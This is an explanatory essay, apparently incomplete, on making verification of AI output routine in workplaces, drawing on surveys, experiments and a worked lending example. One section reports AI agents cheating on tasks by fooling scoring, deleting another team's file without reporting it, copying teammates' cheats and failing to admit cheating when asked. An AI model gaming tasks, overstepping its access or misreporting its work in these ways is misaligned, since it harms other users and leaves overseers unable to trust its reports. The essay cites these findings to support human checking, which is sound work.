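# Making it normal to check AI output at work: how organisations can remove the social cost of verification

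## What it means to check AI output, and why a check can offend

Verification of AI output, or checking, means comparing something an AI system has produced against data, its sources, a test or one's own judgement before anyone acts on it. The output may be a recommendation, a draft, a summary or a piece of code. Much of it reaches people second-hand, when a colleague asks an AI tool a question and passes on the answer. Checking that answer is no longer a private matter, because the colleague has sent it under their own name.

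Suppose you work at a lender, and a colleague forwards you an AI tool's recommendation to approve a business loan because the applicant's revenue has grown three years running. You would like to see the accounts behind that claim. Your colleague is the *sender*, the person who passes AI-supported work to someone else and answers for it. The *checker* is whoever verifies the output, in this case you, though the sender could also have checked it before forwarding it. Asking for the accounts is reasonable, but your colleague can still read the request as "I doubt you looked at them". You hesitate because of the check's *social cost*, the loss of goodwill, standing or reputation that someone risks by checking or by being checked. If you decide that the awkwardness isn't worth it, the loan goes forward, perhaps without anyone having compared the revenue claim with the accounts.

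### Who might mind

Checking AI output may offend the person who sent it, and a survey of office workers suggests why. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534. One open question asked what counts as good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches you. Of those who answered, 630 people (63.6%) treated reading and verifying the output as the minimum a sender should do before handing it over. Asking to check the output therefore hints that the sender may have skipped a step most colleagues regard as basic. This can feel like an accusation to a sender who did check, while one who didn't has to admit it.

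Offence also runs the other way in these answers, and rather more loudly. One respondent found it rude when colleagues "chuck dirty slop at me" without reviewing it. Another called it insulting when a co-worker asked an AI tool for a legal analysis and then used it to argue with the respondent, whose own field was law. Fourteen people singled out the label that asks the recipient to verify AI-generated content, which one of them described as subcontracting the work. So a sender who skips the check runs a social risk too, but a later and less certain one, since somebody has to notice first. The person who asks for the accounts runs the risk straight away. (The survey covers one technology company, and it records what people expect of others. How the same people react when a colleague checks *them* is a separate question.)

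Checking can also offend the manager who chose the tool. Some of the Microsoft respondents described employers that require, measure or reward AI use, and one said that everyone feeds their work into the tool, "because they tell me to". If a manager has staked some credibility on a product, regularly asking for the underlying accounts can seem like criticism of the decision to buy it. The survey did not test this inference about managers, but a junior employee could easily draw it before sending such a request.

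Checking can also harm the checker's reputation, since colleagues may see them as slow or hostile to AI. Fifty respondents (5.0%) either saw no need to disclose AI use or argued for the opposite duty, and some of them regarded failing to use AI as the real professional lapse. They are a small minority, but a checker doesn't usually know which colleagues belong to it. In some teams, however, checking earns respect. One respondent, whom AI helps a lot, said the bottleneck had moved from producing work to verifying it, and that the most reliable co-workers are those who catch wrong assumptions before the work ships.

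### Why doubt about a statement touches the person who made it

In a 1979 essay on believing someone, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote, "It is an insult and it may be an injury not to be believed." J. L. Austin had made a similar point in 1946 about refusing to accept another person's "I know" or "I promise". Both remarks sound right, but the reason isn't obvious, because a speaker could in principle treat doubt about a statement as a question about whether it is true.

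According to Hazlett (2017), a speaker who tells somebody something presupposes their own credibility on the matter and invites the listener into a joint activity, the passing on of knowledge. A listener who refuses because they doubt the speaker's credibility turns down the invitation on the ground that the speaker isn't competent to take part. This offends because the speaker presupposed that they were credible, as a comparison from Malcolm's *How to Insult and Compliment a Testifier* illustrates. A patient who refuses treatment because they judge the doctor incompetent insults the doctor, but a person with no medical training and no pretensions to any would not mind the same judgement.

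Malcolm's own position is narrower than Anscombe's sentence. He holds that disbelieving someone is an insult only when it rests on a low opinion of their accuracy or honesty. Suppose a friend who checked the club's website yesterday tells you the match is on 7 September, but you saw this morning that the club had moved it to the 8th. You don't insult your friend by rejecting the claim, because your friend had good grounds for it and you merely have newer ones. But if you reject a friend's claim about chemistry because this friend tends to make things up, that is an insult, even if experience bears you out. Malcolm also allows for degrees of insult, down to a mere "testimonial discourtesy".

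In the lender's office, you have held back agreement until you see the accounts, but you have not rejected anything yet. Your colleague cannot see your reason. You may want the accounts because AI tools sometimes get figures wrong, or because you think this colleague is careless, and the email looks the same in both cases. For Malcolm, the insult lies in the listener's actual judgement, whether or not the speaker finds out. But in offices, the speaker often feels insulted even though the listener made no such judgement.

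Questioning AI output can offend the sender even though the claim originated with the software, because the sender answers for the work. Of the people Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed, 216 (21.8%) said that a sender should understand AI-supported work well enough to explain and defend it. The more seriously a sender takes that duty, the harder it becomes to hear a question about the output as being only about the output. Conscientious colleagues may therefore be the easiest to offend, and they are also the ones an organisation would least like to discourage.

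If a check offends because of the reason the sender infers for it, an organisation can try to supply a different reason. An *optional check*, which someone makes only when they choose to, leaves the sender wondering why they and this piece of work were singled out. A *rule-based check* follows from a published rule or a random draw, regardless of who did the work, so the sender has much less to wonder about. The best-known similar practice is the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part before a critical action can go ahead. The standard example is the handling of nuclear weapons. Because the rule applies to everyone in the job, officers can't infer anything about their own standing from the second person's presence.

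Similar habits appear in what researchers call high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous operations with few accidents. People there routinely cross-check one another, and questioning someone's reading of an instrument needn't imply anything about their ability. Offices can borrow from them with some caution, because a mistake on a flight deck usually becomes obvious quickly, while a bad loan can look like a good one for years.

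### Why check a tool that is usually right

How often an AI tool is right varies a great deal with the tool, the task and what one counts as a failure. This is part of the reason to check even a tool that is said to be nearly always right, despite the offence a check can cause.

The most recent figures measure how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) cheat on ordinary tasks, which means reaching the goal by a shortcut that fools the scoring, defeats the purpose of the task or crosses a boundary. They come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the security firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026 of its tests on AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, another recent Google model, in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds 4.1% for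 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

Each percentage is an average over 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan's own researchers wrote, set in 11 software environments and ran five times per variant. The scenarios do not represent the mix of work at any particular company. The percentages count only cheating, so they leave out honest mistakes such as misreading a balance sheet. They are imprecise, and for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Anthropic cautions that models may behave differently in staged tests if they recognise them as tests. Gray Swan funds the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

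A low cheating rate in one setting gives a buyer only weak evidence about the rate in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

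A checker also cannot settle the matter by asking the tool. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that every model tested on simulated hacking tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that the models did not reliably admit it when the testers asked. The cheating rates included 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Hacking exercises are very different from reviewing loan files, but the finding that models' self-reports are unreliable seems relevant to both.

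Cheating is also only part of what goes wrong. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about incidents from users of AI agents. It classes 6.0% of the incidents as cheating of this kind and 43.4% as "overeagerness", though many carry more than one label. It rates most incidents negligible or minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they cannot show how often such incidents happen because nobody knows how many uses went smoothly.

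None of this amounts to an error rate for office recommendations. An organisation that wants one has to measure it on its own cases.

High average accuracy also leads to *automation deference*, in which people accept a machine's recommendation with too little scrutiny. Psychologists call the resulting errors automation bias. Among the Microsoft respondents, 165 (16.6%) objected to co-workers who treated the model's answer as final. The habit forms easily because someone who accepts every answer from a tool that is right 49 times in 50 will seldom be wrong. They will also get little practice at spotting errors.

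### The lending team

Later sections return to the following invented example. A lending team receives 500 AI recommendations a week. In a normal week, 10 of them (2%) are seriously wrong, meaning that the lender would regret acting on them. One careful checker who examines all 500 catches 6 of the 10 (60%), and the other 4 go through.

The numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The 2% does not come from Gray Swan or any lender, and the 60% reflects only the assumption that a careful person with the accounts open will still miss things. The example also leaves out false alarms, where a checker stops a recommendation that was fine. Over 52 weeks, the team would act on 520 seriously wrong recommendations with no checking and 208 with one careful checker.

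On the same figures, if you check just ten recommendations a week with the same care, you will catch a serious error about once in every 83 checks (1 divided by 0.02 × 0.6), or roughly once in eight weeks. In between, you will have asked colleagues for the accounts about 82 times and found nothing wrong. If those checks were optional, each one could have made the sender wonder what you had against their work.

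## Finding out what checking costs people now

How colleagues would react to 82 fruitless requests for the accounts depends on the team. Some teams would readily send the file each time, while others would be annoyed by the third request. An organisation should find out which kind of team it has before it writes a rule. People also skip checks for reasons other than awkwardness, and a rule that removes the awkwardness will do little for somebody who had no time to open the accounts.

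Asking staff whether they check AI output tends to produce a reassuring answer. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they check its output at least some of the time. An employer who got the same figures from its own staff would learn very little, because "at least some of the time" covers both the person who traces every number and the person who once looked up a date. The survey also concerned the general public's own use of AI, and nobody takes offence when people check answers they asked for themselves.

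Kelley and colleagues also point to an earlier survey by Lee and colleagues (2025), in which knowledge workers named lack of time as a barrier to thinking critically about AI output. So an organisation has to distinguish at least two groups of people who don't check, those who find it too awkward and those who don't have enough time.

### Unchecked work offends too

Sending unchecked work can be more insulting than checking it, and the answers that Choudhuri and colleagues collected at Microsoft help explain why. Of the people who answered, 63.6% expected senders to verify first, and 187 (18.9%) complained that colleagues who skip the checking leave it to the reader. One found it "quite disrespectful" to spend longer understanding a document than the sender had spent creating it. And 149 people (15.0%) described searching a document for signs that anybody had read it. About half of them treated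 stock phrases and formatting as evidence that nobody had.

One respondent loses respect for a colleague who sends obvious slop, finds that respect hard to restore, and stays on guard about whatever the colleague sends next. People fear that asking for evidence will express this kind of lasting suspicion of a particular person, but here a missing check caused it.

Some answers also suggest what would make a check easier to ask for. Forty-eight people (4.8%) wanted senders to say what they had checked and what was still open. If your colleague at the lender writes "I compared the revenue with the accounts but haven't looked at the forecast", you can ask about the forecast without implying any criticism. However, some participants expected that as AI tools grow more agreeable, ordinary disagreement from a colleague will start to feel rude, which could make checks harder to ask for.

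These percentages are easy to misread. The question was open, so each figure counts the people who thought to mention something. The 16.6% who objected to blind acceptance of AI answers are not a minority facing an 83.4% majority in favour of it, because most of the others simply wrote about something else. People with strong views may also have been likelier to reply, and what they think of colleagues may differ from how they treat them. (Choudhuri and colleagues had three AI models sort the answers into themes, and two of the authors reviewed every assignment before it counted.)

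Evidence from outside Microsoft supports this. In September 2025 the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States about "workslop", their word for AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to move the task forward. Of the people who received it, 54% felt annoyed and 22% offended. About half came to see the sender as less creative, capable and reliable, and 42% as less trustworthy. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% of desk workers had received some in the previous month, and 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time.

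Most workslop comes from people the recipient has to keep working with. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that 40% comes from co-workers and that staff send 18% up to their managers. Fortune (2025) reported that some of those managers described redoing a direct report's project themselves. A manager who does this quietly has spent time checking the work, but the sender may never hear that anything was wrong.

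I would put less weight on the financial estimate. BetterUp's figure of $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 comes from multiplying $186 a month by the 40% of staff affected, and the $186 is based on respondents' own estimates of the time they lost. The reputational figures are weak for a different reason. Respondents were describing work they already considered bad, so nobody can tell how much of their irritation was about AI and how much they would have felt towards any careless colleague. This hardly matters to an organisation deciding whether to encourage checks, because a sender who checks first avoids both kinds of irritation.

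### Rejecting good advice to look independent

An organisation that tries to reduce unchecked AI work by monitoring who accepts the AI's advice most often can run into problems, as a field experiment with freelance workers shows.

For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), Almog hired 450 people through Upwork, an online marketplace for contract work, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as bear, clock and truck. Workers chose a category for each image and then saw an AI recommendation. If it differed from their answer, they could keep their answer or switch. Almog told everyone, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time. No worker did better than that alone, and first answers in the control group were right 55.3% of the time.

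The job paid $10, and Almog planned to invite 30% of the workers back at double the rate, guided by scores from a human resources specialist. For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were right. For the others, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Every worker knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to score them on how accurate they were likely to be at the same task with the same AI.

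Workers whose switching was visible switched in 26.2% of rounds, compared with 30.5% for the control group. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. The gap in switching was larger in rounds where the AI disagreed with the worker, at 56% compared with 64%.

These workers relied on the AI less, but they did not become choosier about which recommendations to turn down. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, and the answers were no better. Almog simulated what would have happened if the control group had rejected a random 14% of the recommendations it had accepted. The simulated workers gained 20.4 percentage points of accuracy from the AI, down from 23.8, while the real workers with visible switching gained 20.3. This suggests that the recommendations people turned down because they were being watched were about as well chosen as a random selection.

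Almog explains the behaviour with a small model. Let *p* be the worker's confidence in their first answer and *κ* the probability that the AI is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer whenever *p* is below *κ*. If the worker expects the evaluator to mark them down for relying on AI, they switch only when *p* is below *κ* − *λ*, where *λ* is the size of that penalty, measured in accuracy. With *κ* at 0.85 and an invented penalty of 0.10, a worker who is 60% sure still switches, but one who is 80% sure keeps their own answer even though the AI is more likely to be right. The losses therefore come from cases where the worker feels fairly confident and turning down the AI is easiest to justify.

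The workers seem to have feared looking unsure of their own judgement. After the task, Almog let them choose which of three strengths their public feedback would highlight: effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. In the control group 11.9% chose confidence. Among workers who had heard that the feedback would also report whether their AI use was above average, 25.8% did. (This part of the experiment is a little leading, because the instructions reminded the second group that heavy reliance might worry future employers.)

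Reassuring workers didn't help. Half of those whose switching was visible also learned that the specialist had been told of their strong record on the platform, and they behaved just like the other half. Many said afterwards that the praise had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

They were also right to fear a penalty. When 93 of the rehired workers evaluated other people's profiles, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended on picking an accurate partner. Someone who reached the same accuracy with fewer switches was probably better at the task unaided, but that didn't justify the penalty because the partner would be using the AI.

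Almog suspects that the effect is stronger in offices, because managers' criteria are vaguer than the specialist's were. That is plausible but untested, and colleagues who have worked together for years may care less about a single impression. The task was also unusual in that the AI outperformed every worker, so switching more often was nearly always an improvement. At the lender, the tool and the loan officer draw on different information, so overruling the tool will sometimes be right.

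I think the warning holds anyway. A loan officer can accept a recommendation to avoid an argument, or reject it to look independent, without opening the accounts. If managers praise people for disagreeing with the AI, they may get more disagreement but no more checking. Worry about appearances could even discourage checking, because a loan officer who wants to seem sure may prefer not to be seen looking anything up. In a March 2026 revision, Almog cites a theoretical paper by Dai and Singh (2020) on how concern for reputation may lead decision-makers to avoid informative diagnostic tools.

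### Paying for using AI, or for admitting it

Asking to check AI-supported work also draws attention to the sender's use of AI, which people in many settings hold against them. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants in total, which found that people who use AI at work both expect and receive lower ratings for competence and motivation.

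*People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four studies. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task with either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to find them lazier and easier to replace, and said they would be less inclined to mention the tool. In the second, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than either of the other groups, so they were not objecting to help itself.

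The last two experiments matter more for a diagnosis because they show where the penalty disappears. Among 1,718 people who played hiring managers, those who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users leaned towards candidates who used it daily. In the fourth experiment, the penalty disappeared for a digital task that clearly suited AI, and AI users were rated slightly higher than non-users. The evaluators were strangers reading short descriptions, so the experiments don't show how people judge a colleague with a long record of good work. The studies also date from 2025 or earlier, and *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) argues that AI use reveals less about a person as the tools become standard. A lending team in which everyone drafts with AI every day may have little of this penalty left.

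Researchers disagree about who is penalised most for using AI. Reif and colleagues found a similar penalty whatever the age, gender or occupation of the employee they described. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers of identical code rated an engineer's competence 9% lower on average if they believed the engineer had used AI. The drop was larger for women and older workers. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* suggests this may be because observers take AI use by members of lower-status groups as a cover for the incompetence that stereotypes already assign to them. An employer can't settle this from the literature, but it can compare answers from its own groups of staff if each group is large enough to keep the answers anonymous.

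Disclosing AI use doesn't solve the problem either, because people who disclose it are trusted less (Schilke and Reimann, 2025, *The transparency dilemma*). Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports some results from their 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less on learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when people added that a human had reviewed the output. It fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use.

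Trust also fell whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary, so a rule that requires checking may not remove all suspicion. Disclosure differs from checking, because even a compulsory disclosure tells the reader something about how the sender worked, and being picked for a rule-based check does not. Still, the finding is a reason to test the rule on real colleagues before relying on it. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), a University of Arizona article for general readers, Schilke and Reimann suggest that the loss of trust could be smaller in a workplace that treats AI use as normal. They think this is likely but have not shown it.

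Some people respond to the penalty by hiding their use of AI. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026), as summarised by Choudhuri and colleagues, reports that freelancers don't volunteer that they use AI because they assume clients can tell, although clients want to be told. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes workers who cut telltale phrases and add a calculated number of mistakes to pass AI text off as their own. Checkers who look for signs of AI to decide what to examine will miss this work, and may waste time correcting mistakes that workers added on purpose.

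The same paper describes another kind of output that goes unchecked, the AI-written meeting record. One project lead said that the tool left out tasks the group had assigned and recorded passing remarks as tasks. Because people expect the tool to capture the meeting, fewer of them attend, and so fewer can spot the mistakes. Low attendance may explain the lack of checking here better than politeness does, since the record has no author to offend.

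### Being blamed for overruling the AI

People may also fear being blamed if they overrule an AI recommendation and turn out to be wrong. Almog points out that AI recommendations, unlike advice from a colleague in a meeting, leave a durable record that others can audit. If a loan officer approves a loan against the tool's recommendation and the borrower defaults, anyone can look up that the officer overruled the tool.

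Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, tested something close to this fear. Participants imagined being new at a consulting firm and having to prepare a market analysis. They saw that others at the firm usually consulted either an AI tool or a senior analyst, depending on the version of the story. The story had them follow or break this custom, and the client then disliked the result. Participants who broke the custom reported more regret, with no significant difference between those who had seen it from colleagues and those who had seen it from a superior. Choosing the AI also brought more regret on average than choosing the analyst, but the gap was smaller where using the AI was the custom.

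So in a firm where everybody follows the tool's advice, a new employee who goes against it and fails can expect to feel worse than one who follows it and fails. That gives people a reason to keep quiet about a recommendation they doubt, even when nobody would punish them for speaking up. However, the participants were only imagining the situation, and choosing where to seek advice is a milder act than overruling advice already on file.

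Clinicians seem to face pressure both to follow AI and to avoid relying on it. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged fictitious advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. Almog cites a study by Yang and colleagues (2025) in which physicians also thought less of the clinical skills of peers who relied on generative AI. A clinician who follows the AI may therefore lose standing with patients and colleagues, while one who overrules it may worry about having to defend the decision if the patient comes to harm.

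None of these experiments measured how often clinicians face lawsuits or disciplinary action for overruling AI, and a drop in rated competence is a poor guide to what a court would decide. The risk probably depends on local law, the accepted standard of care and what the hospital's policy tells clinicians to do with a recommendation. A hospital should ask its lawyers, its insurer and the professional regulator about this risk before it surveys staff, because staff will ask about it. If they don't know, clinicians' fear of legal or disciplinary action is reasonable, and managers shouldn't treat it as a misunderstanding to correct through training.

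Internal discipline is easier to investigate. Suppose two loan officers each lose the lender £200,000, one by accepting a bad AI recommendation and the other by overruling a good one. If the lender makes only the second officer explain the loss to a committee, the rest of the team learns that overruling the AI is riskier for them than accepting its recommendation, whatever the written policy.

### A short diagnostic

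The survey should ask about recent events where possible, because people tend to answer general questions by describing how they think they should behave. It could also borrow a useful technique from Hwang and colleagues, who asked freelancers first what the AI policy allowed and then what they would do "in reality". People will still present themselves somewhat favourably. Almog cites Ling, Kale and Imas (2025), who found that people under-report their AI use even in a low-stakes university survey. The manager who chose the tool should not run the survey, and it should ask for respondents' roles but never their names.

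Six questions are enough:

1. Think of the last five pieces of AI-supported work that a colleague sent you. For how many did you compare at least one claim with its source, the data or a test before using it?
2. The last time you had a doubt about such work and let it go, what was the main reason? (No time; no access to the source; not enough knowledge to judge; the tool is usually right; I didn't want to seem to doubt the sender; I didn't want to seem slow or hostile to AI; I feared blame if I was wrong; this hasn't happened.)
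3. Whose AI-supported work would you find hardest to question: a peer's, a senior colleague's, a specialist's, your manager's or a junior colleague's?
4. If a colleague asked you for the evidence behind AI-supported work you had sent, what would you assume? (It's routine; they noticed something specific; they doubt my work.)
5. What would most of your colleagues assume if you asked them?
6. In the past month, have you accepted an AI recommendation you thought was wrong, or rejected one you thought was probably right? What made you do it?

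The second question separates the social reasons from the practical ones. If most of the lending team say they had no time or couldn't get at the accounts, the lender should fix that before it tackles the social reasons. Junior staff will probably answer differently from managers, so an average over the whole department could hide the people who find it hardest to ask for evidence. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026), 248 knowledge workers responded to imagined work situations, and those using AI for a task were less inclined to ask colleagues for help afterwards. The effect was stronger among staff without management duties than among managers. Asking for help is different from asking for evidence, but both involve approaching a colleague and admitting that you are not sure.

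Comparing the answers to questions four and five can show whether staff misjudge their colleagues. Suppose 40 people at the lender answer, and 31 say they would take a request for the accounts as routine, but only 12 think that most colleagues would. The fear is then largely mistaken, and publishing both numbers may reduce it. Almog mentions research by Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) in which simple information corrected a misperception of this kind. If instead only 12 people would take the request as routine and 12 think that most colleagues would, the fear is accurate. Telling staff not to worry would then probably help as little as reassurance did on Upwork, and the lender would have to change what a request means to colleagues.

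People may also claim to be more relaxed than they are, so the lender should compare the answers with its records. The most useful comparison is whose forwarded recommendations get checked. Suppose the team handles 2,000 recommendations over four weeks, 800 forwarded by senior staff and 1,200 by junior staff. The files show that somebody asked for evidence or opened the accounts in 40 of the senior cases (5%) and 240 of the junior ones (20%). That gap could reflect deference to rank, or junior staff could be handling riskier loans, so the lender should compare loans of similar size and type. If the gap remains, and answers to the third question also point to senior colleagues, deference to rank is probably the cause. The lender should also include records of how often people overrule the AI, though these are hard to interpret alone.

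Counting the mistakes in each person's work is mostly useless at this stage. At the lending team's usual rates, a careful checker who re-examines 50 of one sender's recommendations has about a 55% chance of finding no mistakes (0.988^50). The team could therefore learn almost nothing from a clean result about whether a senior colleague's work needs checking.

Answers to the last question can help an organisation avoid choosing the wrong remedy. If people mostly accept advice they think is wrong, the organisation should look at what happened to the last few who overruled the tool and lost money. A campaign urging people to challenge the AI more could make their decisions worse if they mostly reject advice they think is right.

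## Making the check a rule that applies to everyone

If staff at a lender hear a request for the accounts as an accusation, the lender can change this by no longer leaving the request to individual choice. When you choose to ask for the accounts, your colleague has good reason to wonder why. But if you ask because every loan above a certain size requires it, or because software picked this loan at random, your colleague can't infer your opinion of them from the request, since you would have sent it regardless.

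### What a sender learns from a check

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts numbers on this. Suppose a loan officer gives even odds that her manager thinks poorly of her work. She also believes that a manager with a low opinion of her would check her recommendations 90% of the time, and one with a good opinion 10% of the time. Then the manager checks one:

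P(low opinion | check) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Of 100 hypothetical officers in her position, 50 have a manager who thinks poorly of them, and 45 of those get a check. The other 50 have a manager who thinks well of them, and 5 of those get a check. So 45 of the 50 officers who get a check are right to feel criticised, and after one email the probability that her manager thinks poorly of her has risen from 50% to 90%.

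Now suppose the manager has to check every recommendation. All 100 officers are checked, and 50 of them have a manager with a low opinion of them, so an officer's estimate that her manager has a low opinion of her stays at 50%. The same holds if software picks 20% of recommendations blindly, because it picks 10 officers from each group.

Most organisations will end up with a mixture of randomly drawn checks and extra checks that people choose to make. With a 20% draw, a manager with a low opinion checks 20% of the time because of the draw and 90% of the remaining 80% by choice, for a total of 92%. A manager with a good opinion checks 28% of the time. If the officer can't tell which kind of check she received, her belief that the manager has a low opinion rises to 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.28), or about 77%.

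| Arrangement | Chance of a check if the manager thinks poorly of her | Chance if the manager thinks well of her | Her belief in a low opinion after a check | Her belief after no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional checks only | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Every recommendation | 100% | 100% | 50% | (never happens) |
| Blind 20% draw only | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% draw plus optional checks | 92% | 28% | 77% | 10% |

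The 77% is a little disappointing, and drawing a larger share of recommendations lowers it only slowly. Drawing half of them would bring it down to 63%. The lender could instead label each check as drawn or chosen. The drawn checks would then be harmless (50%), but the figure would return to 90% for anyone who received a chosen one, and people with a real doubt about a particular loan would be as reluctant to raise it as before.

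A compromise is to let anyone anonymously add a recommendation to the week's list of checks, and to send the list out as "this week's checks". Nobody should call the whole list random, because that would be false and somebody would eventually find out. But because the other items are drawn at random, a person with a doubt is less exposed, and the sender can plausibly put the check down to chance.

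The calculation also helps explain why telling people "it's nothing personal" does so little. A manager who thought poorly of the officer would say the same thing, so the officer learns nothing from hearing it.

All of this depends on the officer believing that the rule is blind. She may doubt it if the lender announces the rule the week after her bad loan, or if "high-risk sectors" turns out to mean only the sector she handles. A checker can also reveal an opinion of colleagues by spending two minutes on one person's file and an hour on another's. So the rule should specify what the checker opens and compares, as well as which files they look at. Staff may also infer something from a universal rule about how management sees the whole team, which the calculation leaves out.

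### Experiments on control and distrust

Economists have tested a similar argument with real money. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Falk and Kosfeld gave one player, the agent, 120 points and let the agent pass any number of them to another player, the principal, who received two points for each one passed. Before the agent chose, the principal could either set no minimum or require at least 10 points. Agents gave less on average when the principal set the minimum, even though it ruled out transfers below 10.

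In another version of the experiment, the same minimum was set from outside, and agents gave more than when their own principal had imposed it. The constraint was identical in both cases, so the difference seems to come from how agents interpreted the principal's decision. An optional check differs from a rule-based one in roughly the same way.

The original result looks too strong, though. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the low and medium minimums four times with 476 students. They mostly confirmed that some agents respond to control by giving less than they would have given freely. But this loss was usually too small to cancel out what the principal gained from the minimum. A public catalogue of replications, FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, records the outcome as mixed.

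Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then ran the game with 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose, so that the points were only imaginary. This time the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits. People seem to resent control more when they imagine it than when their own money depends on the answer. An employer that asks staff how they *would* take a request for evidence may therefore get an exaggerated picture of the offence. (One could also argue that offices resemble the flat-fee version, since a loan officer earns the same salary however graciously she responds.)

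*Legitimacy of Control*, a working paper by Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), reports the experiment most directly relevant to a universal rule. They conjectured that people mind control less if it isn't aimed exclusively at them, or if it protects something the controller already owns. Their example of both was a code of conduct in which a company reserved the right to monitor everybody's computer use to protect staff and company assets.

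They explain the hidden cost through guilt. In their model, the agent feels guilty about giving less than the principal expects, and the guilt over each missing point at least cancels out the benefit of keeping it. So the agent gives whatever they think the principal expects. If a minimum of 10 makes the agent think "this person expects little of me", the agent gives little. If the minimum doesn't lower the expectation, it does no harm. In a lending team, the corresponding worry would be that an officer concludes her manager expects careless work and stops opening the accounts herself.

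To test the first half of the conjecture, Schnedler and Vadovic told principals they had a 50% chance of facing a computer program instead of a person. The program always gave as little as it could. A principal who set a minimum of 10 was therefore guarding against the program as well as the human agent, and the agent knew this.

In the ordinary version of the game, about 37% of agents gave less when the principal imposed the minimum, and 18% cut their gift by 10 points or more. In the version with the program, these shares fell to 9% and 6%. The average hidden cost dropped from 6.88 points to 2.06, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Part of the drop may have occurred because only a third of the agents in the program version gave more than 10 points when free to choose, so the others had nothing extra to take back.

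Principals also behaved as though they understood the difference. In the ordinary game, 23 of 33 imposed the minimum, compared with 32 of 33 with the program. The person who hesitates to ask for the accounts is in the principal's position. If a rule makes that person feel entitled to ask, it removes much of the problem, apart from any effect on how the sender feels.

The published version of the paper explains the result somewhat differently. In *Legitimacy of Control*, Schnedler and Vadovic (2011) predict and confirm fewer negative responses when control "prevents selfishness or theft". Their abstract no longer mentions control that isn't aimed at one person. The selfishness is presumably that of the computer program, so the finding probably survived, though the explanation changed. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because adding the program gave the control a second target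 and also gave the principal an obvious excuse for wanting protection. A version with a generous program would have separated them.

Applying the rule to everyone may not be enough, because a rule that guards against nothing in particular could still come across as general distrust. An organisation would be wise to give a reason for the check as well, which is fairly easy with AI. A lender, for example, can write at the top of its rule that the tool is seriously wrong about once in 50 recommendations. The check then has a clear purpose that has nothing to do with any colleague.

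The participants were anonymous students making a single decision, with about 33 pairs in each version of the game. A minimum also takes away some of the agent's freedom, while a check leaves the sender free to write what they like. The experiments make the argument for rule-based checks more believable, but the size of the effect among colleagues who share an office for years is unknown.

### How two-person rules work in practice

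Nuclear weapons crews, banks and software firms have long used rules of this kind, and each had to decide who counts as a second person.

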